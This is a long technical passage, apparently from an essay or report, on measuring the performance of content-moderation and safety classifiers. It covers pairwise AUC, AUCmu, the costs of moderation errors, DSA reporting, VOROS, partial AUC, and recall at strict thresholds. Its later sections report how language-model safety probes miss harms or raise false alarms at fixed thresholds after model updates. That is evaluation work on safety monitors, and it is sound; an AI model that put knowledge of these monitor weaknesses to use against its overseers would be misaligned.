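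Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, defend equal weights because they stop common classes from masking risks in rare ones. They criticise AUC for counting ranking errors without regard to their size. In their example, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75, but one gives a misranked negative a score of 0.8 and the other 0.7. Their alternative, the Fragility Index, penalises large errors more heavily, but it averages over ordered pairs exactly as M does, so a failure to separate a category from safe content carries the same small weight.

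### AUCμ

Kleiman and Page (2019), in *AUCμ*, object to how M ranks items within each pair. With two classes, a classifier that gives the correct class the higher probability every time must have an AUC of 1. M lacks this property when there are three or more classes, as these three messages show:

| True category | Harassment score | Self-harm score | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
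| self-harm | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| safe | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The highest score in each row belongs to the true category, so every label is right. But the harassment message has the lowest harassment score of the three. Both AUCs that use the harassment score are therefore 0, the other four are 1, and M is 4/6, or 0.67.

AUCμ ranks the messages in a pair by their position relative to the decision boundary between the two categories. If all errors cost the same, the boundary lies where the two categories' scores are equal, so the ranking uses the difference between them. The harassment score minus the self-harm score is 0.05 for the harassment message and −0.05 for the self-harm message, so AUCμ ranks them correctly. It also ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its value is 1. Like M, AUCμ is 0.5 for random scores and does not depend on the sizes of the categories.

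The right measure depends on how the operator uses the scores. If the system assigns each message to its highest-scoring category, it makes no mistakes here, and M is misleading. If it sets a separate threshold for each category, as OpenAI's customers can, any harassment threshold low enough to catch the harassment message also flags the other two. M reflects that problem, but AUCμ does not.

Gao, Xu and colleagues argue for AUCμ with a similar example in *Towards Decision-Friendly AUC* (2023). They subtract 0.2 from all three scores of one item, which cannot change its highest-scoring class. M falls from 0.67 to 0.5, while AUCμ stays at 1. They also show that an AUCμ of 1 does not guarantee correct labels. A class 1 item with scores of (0.9, 0.1) and a class 2 item with scores of (0.8, 0.2) are ranked correctly, but both get label 1. To label both correctly, the operator has to add a constant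 to one class's scores first, such as 0.7 for class 2.

AUCμ also lacks one of M's advantages, which is that M doesn't change when one category's scores are rescaled. Dividing all the self-harm scores in the table by four leaves M at 0.67 but lowers AUCμ from 1 to 0.67, because the differences between scores change. AUCμ therefore needs scores on a common scale. The model that Markov and colleagues describe has a separate output unit for each category, so 0.4 for harassment may not mean the same as 0.4 for self-harm.

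Kleiman and Page's measure can take error costs into account. Let $C_{ik}$ be the cost of treating a message from category k as category i, and $s_k$ the message's score for k. For the pair i and j, the ranking then uses

$$\sum_k (C_{jk}-C_{ik})\,s_k$$

which is how much more it would cost, on average, to choose j than i. With equal costs this reduces to $s_i - s_j$. If a missed threat costs 100 and a false alarm 1, and other categories are left aside, the ranking for threats and safe messages uses 100 times the threat score minus the safe score.

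These costs change the order of messages within a pair but not the pair's weight in the average. By default, AUCμ gives safe pairs 14% of the total weight, as M does. Changing that requires separate pair weights, which LightAutoML's Python function *auc_mu* accepts. An obvious choice is to weight each pair in proportion to the product of its two categories' prevalences. Safe pairs then get 99.9% of the total weight in the million messages. But harassment against safe gets 82% and threatening hate against safe only 4.5%, so good results on common harms can now hide errors on rare ones.

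### Messages with several labels

AUCμ, like M, has no rule for a message that belongs to both categories being compared. The problem is worst for nested categories such as hate and hate/threatening, since every message in hate/threatening is also in hate.

Imagine a perfect multi-label classifier, which scores 1 for every label that applies and 0 for every other. For the pair hate and hate/threatening, an evaluator has three ways to handle the messages that carry both labels:

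- Dropping them removes all the threatening hate, so there is nothing left to compare.
- Counting them in both categories gives the perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5 on the hate score, because all the messages tie at 1. On the threatening score it gets about 0.91 with the proportions in Markov and colleagues' random sample, where 0.03% of messages were threatening hate and 0.17% were hate of any kind. The pair's value is 0.71.
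- Assigning each message to its most serious category gives 0.5 on the hate score and 1 on the threatening score, or 0.75 for the pair.

The problem comes from the hate score, because M is higher when a classifier gives non-threatening hate a higher hate score than threatening hate, and there is no reason to want that. A sensible classifier may do the opposite, since a threat against a group is often the clearer case of hate. Under the most-serious rule, that classifier could get an AUC of 0 on the hate score and only 0.5 for the pair.

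OpenAI's scheme has seven nested pairs. If each has a value of 0.75 and the other 84 pairs are perfect, M is 0.981. A perfect classifier therefore loses 0.019, more than four times the loss when one harm becomes nearly indistinguishable from safe content.

Categories that overlap without being nested cause milder problems. Dropping the shared messages removes cases such as harassment that urges someone to self-harm, which may be among the worst in the test set. The most-serious rule requires ranking harms by severity, although M is supposed to work without such judgements. Treating each combination of the 13 labels as its own category would create up to 8,192 categories, most with no examples.

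One-versus-rest AUC avoids this difficulty because every message either has a label or lacks it. It is the natural choice for multi-label data, but safe content again makes up most of the negatives. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) also points out that one example can appear in several of the comparisons. If a threatening, hateful message gets low scores in every category, it lowers the AUC for hate, hate/threatening and perhaps harassment and violence, so the average counts one mistake several times.

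Inan and colleagues also use a method they call 1-vs-benign, which tests each category on only its positives and the benign messages. Applying this to AUC gives the 13 comparisons with safe content that M dilutes, and it works for nested labels. They warn that it can give optimistic results, because dropping messages whose only harms are of other kinds removes hard negatives. For example, a test of hate/threatening would contain no ordinary hate, although telling the two apart is the main difficulty. They used this easier test for rival services whose categories did not match the test data, and one-versus-rest for Llama Guard, so the difference in method favoured the rivals.

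An evaluator can combine these methods by comparing each harm with safe messages on that harm's own score. For nested labels, such as hate and threatening hate, the evaluator also compares threatening with non-threatening hate on the threatening score, but leaves out the reverse comparison because it has no useful meaning.

### Weights derived from the predictions

Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, also criticise M for masking weak pairs. They propose calculating weights from the data so that nobody has to choose them. Their method draws a one-versus-rest ROC curve for each class and averages the curves using these weights. To get the weights, they transform the model's predicted probabilities so that the classes' scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each class's weight is its average transformed score divided by the sum of these averages over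 all classes.

For uncorrelated yes-or-no outcomes, the weight is proportional to the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

This increases with p, so common classes get the most weight. In the million messages, the safe category would get 99.0% of the weight and threatening hate 0.14%. That is more than threatening hate's 0.03% share of the messages, but far less than the 25% it would get in an equal average over the four categories.

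The paper describes its method as giving more weight to more unbalanced classes, but in its results the rarest classes have some of the lowest weights. In a medical data set with 19 classes, healthy patients made up 34.9% of the samples and had the highest weight, while three rare benign conditions had the lowest. A moderation team worried about rare harms would want the rare classes to have more weight.

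The weights also apply to classes, so they cannot single out a weak pair. They come from each model's predictions, so two models can be graded with different weights. Hand objected to the AUC's implied costs for the same reason.

Giudici and colleagues tested four models on company credit ratings. A random forest had the highest equal-weight average of one-versus-rest AUCs, at 0.89, but scored only 0.67 on the new measure. A decision tree averaged 0.80 and scored highest on the new measure, at 0.77. They regard the new measure's wider spread between models as better discrimination and its lower values as suitably cautious. Neither the spread nor the lower values show that the decision tree would lead to better credit decisions, and the study did not compare the new measure with M.

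### Publishing the whole matrix

Defenders of M can answer most of these objections by publishing the pairwise AUCs beside the average. M then serves as a summary of a table that readers can check. Suppose a supplier published this matrix for the four categories, where each row uses the score for the category named on the left:

| Score | Against harassment | Against self-harm | Against threatening hate | Against safe |
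|---|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | – | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| self-harm | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| threatening hate | 0.60 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| safe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | – |

M is 0.90, and the one-versus-rest average at the prevalences of the million messages is 0.92. Both averages hide weaknesses that the matrix shows. The self-harm score is poor at separating self-harm from safe messages (0.75), which matters to a helpline, and harassment will flood the queue of a team that handles threats (0.60).

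A customer that has the pairwise AUCs, and not just M, can also recalculate the averages. It can put its own prevalences into the one-versus-rest formula to work out the AUC for each category on its own traffic, provided that the messages within each category resemble the supplier's. It can also give more weight to pairs that include the safe category, or ignore confusion between two harms that it handles in the same way.

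For 14 categories the matrix has 182 entries, or 91 if the supplier averages the two directions for each pair. The supplier should keep the directions separate, because a customer's threshold uses only one. A shorter version could give M as well as the average over safe pairs and the lowest few entries. It could also give the number of examples behind each figure, since an entry based on only a few examples of threats may be low by chance.

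Reporting the pairwise values seldom takes suppliers much extra work, because a program that computes M has already calculated them, but standard software tends to discard them. For example, scikit-learn can return a one-versus-rest value for each category but only the average for one-versus-one, so the evaluator needs to write a short loop over pairs. OpenAI's 2026 document gives one AUPRC per category and no pairwise figures, so developers cannot tell whether the low value for threatening harassment comes from confusion with safe messages or with ordinary harassment.

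The matrix lists each pair separately, so a good result on one pair can't hide a poor result on another. But each entry is still an AUC, which can hide a failure within that pair. Classifier A had a respectable AUC of 0.925 for threatening hate, measured almost entirely against safe messages, but at a cost ratio of 100 it did no better than flagging nothing.

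## Whether the costs of moderation errors can be stated

At a cost ratio of 100, classifier A was no better than flagging nothing, but at 5,000 it had much lower costs than B. Someone who has no idea which ratio applies can't use either result. Hand and Till designed M for that situation, which they thought almost unavoidable with more than two categories. Researchers have barely tried to measure the costs of moderation errors, but many decisions need only rough estimates of them.

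### Who bears the errors

If a classifier misses a message about self-harm, the person who wrote it may not get help. If it misses a threat, most of the harm falls on the person threatened. A false flag harms the speaker, whose post disappears or whose account is suspended, and the people who would have read the post. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, give the example of Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content, whose errors came to light through leaked company documents. Flags that go to human review also take up reviewers' time and expose them to disturbing material.

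The costs of moderation errors have no common unit, and the platform doesn't bear all of them. It pays its reviewers, but other people suffer most of the harm that a missed threat causes.

Costs also depend on what the operator does with a flag. A false self-harm flag is a small annoyance if it only brings up a helpline number, but it is serious if it sends the police to someone's home. A platform therefore needs separate costs for each combination of category and response.

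Complaints give some idea of how often moderation errors occur, but not how bad they are. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms over both excessive and insufficient removal. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that it had found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases by May 2026. Complaints also undercount misses, because people usually notice when their own post disappears, while an overlooked self-harm message may never lead to a complaint. Even for wrongful removals, appeals are a poor guide to the error rate. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* (Davy) points out that some groups of users appeal much more readily than others.

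### Asking users

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to obtain the costs by survey. They showed 136 social media users 40 tweets, half of them hateful, together with the decisions of a fictional platform, and asked how strongly people agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half of the participants answered on a scale with no upper limit, where someone who minds one decision twice as much as another should give it twice the number. Ratios between answers are meaningful on such a scale, which they are not on an ordinary five-point one. After rescaling so that each person's largest answer was 100, the typical ratings were:

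| Decision | Rating |
|---|---|
| Flag a hateful post | +18.15 |
| Leave a harmless post alone | +36.32 |
| Flag a harmless post | −16.69 |
| Leave a hateful post alone | −28.08 |
| Send a post to a human reviewer | −4.82 |

If we compare only the two errors, a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false flag. The paper's discussion concludes instead that users mind a false flag more, but this contradicts its own figures. The ratio changes if we also count the correct decisions, as Elkan's rule of measuring every cost from the same baseline requires. Flagging a hateful post instead of missing it raises the rating by 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23. Leaving a harmless post alone instead of flagging it raises the rating by 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01. The cost ratio is then 46.23 / 53.01 = 0.87, so a miss is slightly less bad than a false flag.

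Both ratios are far below the 100 or 500 in the earlier examples. At any ratio below 5.6, flagging nothing gave the lowest weighted error for threatening hate. But there are good reasons not to apply the survey's ratio to severe harms. A flag in the survey only moved the post down the feed. Lammerts and colleagues had described removal in a pilot study, but changed this because removal could be controversial. Participants also judged as bystanders scrolling through a feed, not as the target or author of a post. They agreed closely about misses (0.92 on an index where 0.8 counts as reliable) but much less about false flags (0.39).

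The survey also gives a cost for human review, which reflects users' dislike of waiting up to 24 hours for a decision but leaves out reviewers' wages and distress. If the three negative ratings are the only costs and reviewers are always right, an operator should send a post to a reviewer when its chance of being hateful is between 17% and 71%, and otherwise decide automatically.

Lammerts and colleagues then used the ratings to compare three hate-speech classifiers that could pass uncertain posts to a human. When they counted errors and reviews but gave no credit for correct decisions, the classifier with the lowest accuracy (84.5%, against 85.3% for the other two) had the highest total value. So even cost ratios close to 1 can change which classifier looks best.

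### What platforms have to report

Platforms rarely publish anything about the costs of moderation errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describe enforcement as focused on "high-severity violations". Meta evidently thinks some misses are worse than others, but the reports contain no estimate of how much worse, and they include precision but not recall.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) warned that this wording lets each platform choose the most flattering measure, such as plain accuracy. It argued that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall, because low precision means wrongful interference with free speech and low recall leaves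 people exposed to harm.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report all three figures, with separate rows for each moderation system, such as a classifier. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the figures down by official language. The rules have applied to data since July 2025. They don't require platforms to report costs or break the figures down by type of harm, so a platform can report high overall recall for a classifier that covers several harms but misses most threats.

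The regulation also calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense because recall depends on the harmful content the system failed to remove. To estimate it, a platform must label a sample of what it left online, and for a rare harm that sample must be very large. Wei and colleagues showed in simulations that a platform can reduce the labeling work by sorting content into groups with a classifier and sampling from each group separately.

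If platforms reported precision (P) and recall (R) properly for each harm, readers could apply their own costs. The expected cost per harmful item is

$$c_{FP}\,\frac{R(1-P)}{P} + c_{FN}(1-R)$$

For every 1,000 harmful posts, a classifier with 80% recall and 90% precision misses 200 and removes about 89 harmless ones. A civil-liberties group and a suicide-prevention charity could weigh these errors differently.

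The transparency reports published so far are not good enough for stating the costs of moderation errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardised reports from eight large social networks and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on all eight. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions against content in late 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. This is a precision figure, so it does not measure what TikTok missed.

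Davy calls the accuracy figures published under the DSA "essentially meaningless" and argues that the implementing regulation did not change the definitions of metrics. The regulation names precision and recall, but it leaves sampling and labelling to each platform, whose choices can produce very different figures. The Commission and the platforms were still discussing data quality on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

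### A decision with four categories

Once a team has a set of costs, applying them is easy. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a message belongs to category i, and C(i, j) the cost of taking action j when it does. The team should choose the action j that minimises

$$\sum_i C(i,j)\,p_i$$

The table below gives invented costs for the four categories in the example of a million messages. Each column is an action, either leaving the message alone or sending it to the team that handles a particular harm.

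| True category | Leave alone | Harassment team | Self-harm team | Threat team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| harassment | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| self-harm | 200 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| threatening hate | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Filling in the table's 12 error costs takes only a few judgements. A false flag has a cost of 1, as does sending a harmful message to the wrong team, unless the message is about self-harm, in which case the cost is 50. Each of the three kinds of miss has its own cost.

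Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being safe, 6% of being harassment, 3% of being self-harm and 1% of being threatening hate. The expected costs are:

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 5 × 0.06 + 200 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.01 | 7.30 |
| Harassment team | 0.90 + 50 × 0.03 + 0.01 | 2.41 |
| Self-harm team | 0.90 + 0.06 + 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Threat team | 0.90 + 0.06 + 50 × 0.03 | 2.46 |

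The message should go to the self-harm team, although it is probably safe and is twice as likely to be harassment as self-harm. Sending it there by mistake costs only 1, while failing to send a real self-harm message there costs at least 50.

The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, one label per message and a fixed cost for each false flag. If a message can only be safe or self-harm, these costs justify a flag whenever the chance of self-harm exceeds 1 in 201, so the team would accept up to 200 false flags to find one more real case. With too few reviewers, that many false flags would delay review of the real cases, and each false flag would then cost more than 1.

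### Ranges instead of exact costs

The costs in the table are made up, but the decision hardly depends on their exact values. Suppose the team can agree only that a miss costs 2 to 10 for harassment, 50 to 1,000 for self-harm and 20 to 500 for threatening hate, and that sending self-harm to the wrong team costs 10 to 200. Even at the bottom of every range, sending the message to the self-harm team has the lowest expected cost, at 0.97, compared with 1.21 for the harassment team, 1.26 for the threat team and 1.82 for leaving the message alone. People who disagree about costs by a factor of 20 would therefore make the same choice.

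If a message is either safe or self-harm, the range of 50 to 1,000 does not settle the decision when the chance of self-harm is between about 0.1% and 2%. The average message has a 0.09% chance, so many messages could fall into that band.

Cost ranges can also be enough to show which of two classifiers with fixed thresholds has the lower total cost, for any number of categories. The total cost is the number of errors of each type times the cost of that type, added up. In the worst case for the first classifier, each cost is at the top of its range if that classifier makes more of those errors than the second, and at the bottom if it makes fewer. If the first classifier's total cost is still lower in that case, it is lower for every combination of costs within the ranges.

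Often neither classifier wins everywhere, and then the evaluator has to average. Ratigan and Cowen (2025), in *The VOROS*, propose a way to do this for two classes. The name stands for the volume over the ROC surface, which they build as follows:

1. Combine prevalence and costs into one number, $t = \pi_0 c_{FP}/(\pi_0 c_{FP}+\pi_1 c_{FN})$. This is 1 minus the skew z in a cost curve, so it is close to 1 when false alarms account for most of the potential cost.
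2. For a given t, find the classifier's cheapest operating point and draw the equal-cost line through it. Its slope is t/(1 − t).
3. Measure the area of the ROC square below and to the right of the line. This is the share of all conceivable operating points that would cost more.
4. Stack these areas along a third axis for all values of t between the chosen limits, and divide the volume by the length of that range.

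The points that would cost less than the classifier form a triangle in the top left corner. If the classifier's scaled cost is $c = t\,\text{FPR} + (1-t)(1-\text{TPR})$, the triangle's sides are c/t and c/(1 − t), so the area in step 3 is

$$1 - \frac{c^2}{2t(1-t)}$$

For classifiers A and B on threatening hate, VOROS gives these results:

| Range of cost ratios | A | B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
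| 50 to 200 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.825 |

B had the lower cost throughout the lower range, and Ratigan and Cowen prove that a classifier with the lower cost throughout a range always has the higher VOROS. In the upper range, the two classifiers have equal costs at a ratio of 943, so the result depends on the weighting. Averaging evenly over t puts about 63% of the weight on ratios above 943, where A has the lower cost. An evaluator who considered the lower ratios more likely could choose a different weighting and might prefer B.

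Even a useless classifier can get a high VOROS when the harm is rare. Flagging nothing scores 0.981 in the first row, because almost any other operating point would produce a large number of false alarms. Even over the full range of t, a useless classifier has a VOROS of 0.807, compared with an AUC of 0.5. A VOROS is therefore hard to interpret unless the score for flagging nothing or everything is reported with it.

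Ratigan and Cowen tested the measure on two breast cancer data sets, comparing logistic regression with a random forest (a combination of many decision trees):

| Data set | Model | AUC | VOROS when misses dominate (low t) | VOROS when false alarms dominate (high t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | logistic | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Wisconsin | forest | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Ultrasound images | logistic | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
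| Ultrasound images | forest | 0.933 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

On both data sets, the forest is better when misses account for most of the cost and logistic regression is better when false alarms do. The differences are small, though, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Their third test is more like moderation, since only 492 of 284,807 credit card transactions were fraudulent. One simple model had a lower AUC than another (0.795 against 0.853) but a higher VOROS (0.901 against 0.896). This reversal depends on a mistake in calculating the range of t. Ratigan and Cowen assume that 0.1% to 1% of transactions are fraudulent and that a miss costs 500 to 5,000 times as much as a false alarm, so t could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.67. However, they combined the highest fraud rate with the lowest cost ratio and the lowest fraud rate with the highest cost ratio, which shrinks the range to between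 0.165 and 0.167. The two models have equal expected costs at t = 0.2165, well inside the correct range. At the fraud rate in the data, the model with the lower AUC is better only if a miss costs more than about 2,100 times as much as a false alarm.

VOROS works only for two classes, and Ratigan and Cowen leave an extension to future work. A moderation team could calculate it for each harm separately, but this would leave out the cost of sending a message to the wrong team. VOROS also requires experts who can set limits on the costs.

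### Costs implied by a threshold

A team that has never discussed costs still has a threshold, and the threshold implies a cost ratio. If the threshold minimises expected cost, the slope s of the ROC curve at that point equals the slope of the equal-cost lines, so

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1 s}$$

Suppose that lowering a platform's threshold slightly would catch 3 more of the 300 threats in a million messages but add 600 false alarms. The implied cost ratio is 600 divided by 3, or 200. Recall would rise by 1 percentage point and the false-positive rate by 0.06 points, so the slope of the ROC curve is about 17. Dividing the 3,332 negatives per positive by that slope also gives about 200. A platform that refuses this trade is acting as if a missed threat is less bad than 200 false alarms. If it accepted the previous step, which caught 3 more threats and added 450 false alarms,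 it is also acting as if a missed threat is worse than 150 false alarms.

The calculation needs the precision of the last few items flagged, which is normally lower than the overall precision. Meta's precision of about 90% on Facebook therefore doesn't imply that the company considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss. The removals closest to the threshold could be wrong half the time.

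Sometimes we can infer very little about costs from the threshold. Classifier B's middle corner minimizes its cost for any cost ratio between 5.6 and about 8,300, and classifier A's middle corner minimizes its cost for any ratio between about 350 and 60,000. Two teams could use these very different operating points and still agree that a missed threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The inference also assumes that someone chose the threshold to minimise cost and knew the prevalence and the shape of the curve. Flach and colleagues doubted that most users do this. A team may use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the software's default, not because it considers both errors equally bad. If reviewers can check only 1,180 messages per million, the threshold may reflect the staffing budget instead. Even a carefully chosen threshold reveals only the operator's costs, and the operator may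 give little weight to the person threatened or the speaker wrongly removed.

Implied ratios are still useful for finding inconsistencies. A platform's thresholds might imply that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for self-harm, but 50 times as bad for harassment. Unless false self-harm flags are much more harmful than false harassment flags, the platform is treating a missed insult as worse than a missed suicidal message, and at least one of the thresholds is probably wrong.

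## Whether a good ranking gives a good threshold

A platform that sets one threshold per category operates at a single point on each ROC curve, usually at a false-positive rate far below 1%. The AUC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, as Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) point out in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUC.

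Suppose a classifier ranks 1% of negatives, such as news reports that quote threats, above every real threat and the other 99% below every real threat. Its AUC is 0.99, but at any false-positive rate below 1% it catches no threats. Another classifier ranks 98% of threats above every negative and scores the remaining 2% at random. Its AUC is also 0.99, but it can catch 98% of threats with no false alarms.

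An AUC does guarantee some recall, but very little. Let R be the recall at a false-positive rate α. Recall is at most R below that rate and at most 1 above it, so the AUC is at most αR + (1 − α). Rearranging gives

$$R \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUC}}{\alpha}$$

To guarantee 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the AUC has to be at least 0.9995. Most classifiers have higher recall than their AUC guarantees, but the AUC doesn't show how much higher.

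### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The direct remedy is to choose a false-positive rate, find the threshold that produces it on the test set's negatives, and report the share of positives above that threshold. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that this gives a single decision rule, unlike an average over many thresholds.

The evaluator has to choose a false-positive rate and the negatives on which to measure it. The rate can be based on workload, since 0.1% of a million harmless messages is 1,000 false alarms. The choice of negatives matters just as much. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. At one threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding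 prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A supplier could therefore advertise a low false-positive rate by testing on easy negatives. Measuring the rate on a random sample of real traffic avoids this.

### Partial AUC

A team that knows only the range its false-positive rate will fall in can average recall over that range. This average is the partial AUC. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, define it between two rates α and β as

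$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta R(u)\,du$$

where R(u) is the recall at false-positive rate u. They give an example with four positives and five negatives. One classifier orders 14 of the 20 pairs correctly and another orders 12, so their AUCs are 0.70 and 0.60. At the strict end of the curve, only each classifier's highest-scoring negative counts. One of the first classifier's positives outscores it, compared with two of the second's, so the partial AUCs are 0.25 and 0.50.

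Classifiers A and B, whose ROC curves for threatening hate cross, show how much the choice of range matters:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 10% | 0.475 | 0.617 |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Recall at 10% | 95% | 64% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 1% | 60% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, A has far higher recall, but B has the higher partial AUC from 0 to 10% because its recall is higher over most of that range. Carrington and colleagues cite a similar case from radiology, in which two ROC curves differed significantly at 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

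*Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) argues that a lower limit above zero on the false-positive rate is hard to justify, because nobody knows beforehand what recall it corresponds to. For rare harms the lower limit can be zero, so only the upper limit has to be chosen. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) proposes setting a minimum recall as well as a maximum false-positive rate. Users want both of these limits to be strict, but strict limits leave a small region of the curve with few observations, which makes the estimate less reliable.

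Readers also need to know whether a partial AUC has been divided by the width of its range. Narasimhan and Agarwal divide by it and Carrington and colleagues don't, so B's partial AUC from 0 to 1% is 0.57 by the first definition and 0.0057 by the second. Random scores get 0.005 by Narasimhan and Agarwal's definition, rather than the 0.5 they get for full AUC.

### Reasoning and recall at strict thresholds

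In *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models classify better when they write out their reasoning first. For safety, the researchers used a version of Llama-3-8B that they had fine-tuned for the task, general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-32B, and reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. Their score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe".

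The safety tests covered users' prompts (ToxicChat, AegisSafetyTest and the moderation data of Markov and colleagues), chatbots' responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTestResponse), and both in WildGuardTest. The fine-tuned Llama model had these averages:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
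| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate by almost two thirds. The accuracy figures come from the default threshold of 0.5, at which the model with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe items, a rate few platforms could tolerate.

In this comparison, accuracy was misleading about which option was better at strict thresholds. AUC ranked them correctly, but the AUC gap was only 0.029 while recall differed threefold. Results for other models in the study show that AUC could also be misleading. On the safety tests, Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same AUC with reasoning as without (0.882 and 0.879), but its recall at 1% was 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. Lynx-8B, a model that checks whether answers contain unsupported claims, had a clearly higher AUC with reasoning (0.876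 against 0.843) but lower recall at 1% (35.4% against 46.5%).

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of items the model got wrong. In one example, the model initially gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. A strict threshold can't exclude such a message without also excluding many real positives.

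The effect isn't universal. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores from the two modes raised it to 79.2%. The result tables have no margins of error. On a test set with fewer than 1,000 negatives, a 0.1% limit allows no false positives, so one mislabelled item can change the result. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may differ in newer ones.

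### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

A well-chosen threshold can stop working when the model behind the scores changes. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on public language models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version, kept the same probe and threshold, and ran the same prompts again.

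They did this for 18 combinations of update and data set. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. No AUC moved by more than 0.0058. Four of the 18 show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
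| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu 3, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. (The ratio is slightly higher than these two rates imply because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data.) In the last row, the probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts as before. An operator who monitored only the AUC would have noticed neither change. None of the 18 probes met an earlier benchmark's criteria for needing attention, which are a fall of 0.05 in AUC or an AUC below 0.70.

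This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If benign scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises every score, benign or harmful, by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold rises from 1% to 9.2%, but the AUC stays the same. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores.

The size of the problem depends on the kind of update. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first phase of the study, where nearly all the updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. A deployed chatbot rarely undergoes such a change. In the second phase, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, the rate more than doubled or fell by more than half in three of nine cases. The phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole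 gap. Shire and Kim chose the limits of double and half after seeing their first scores, and the uncertainty ranges for four of the ten increases include a doubling.

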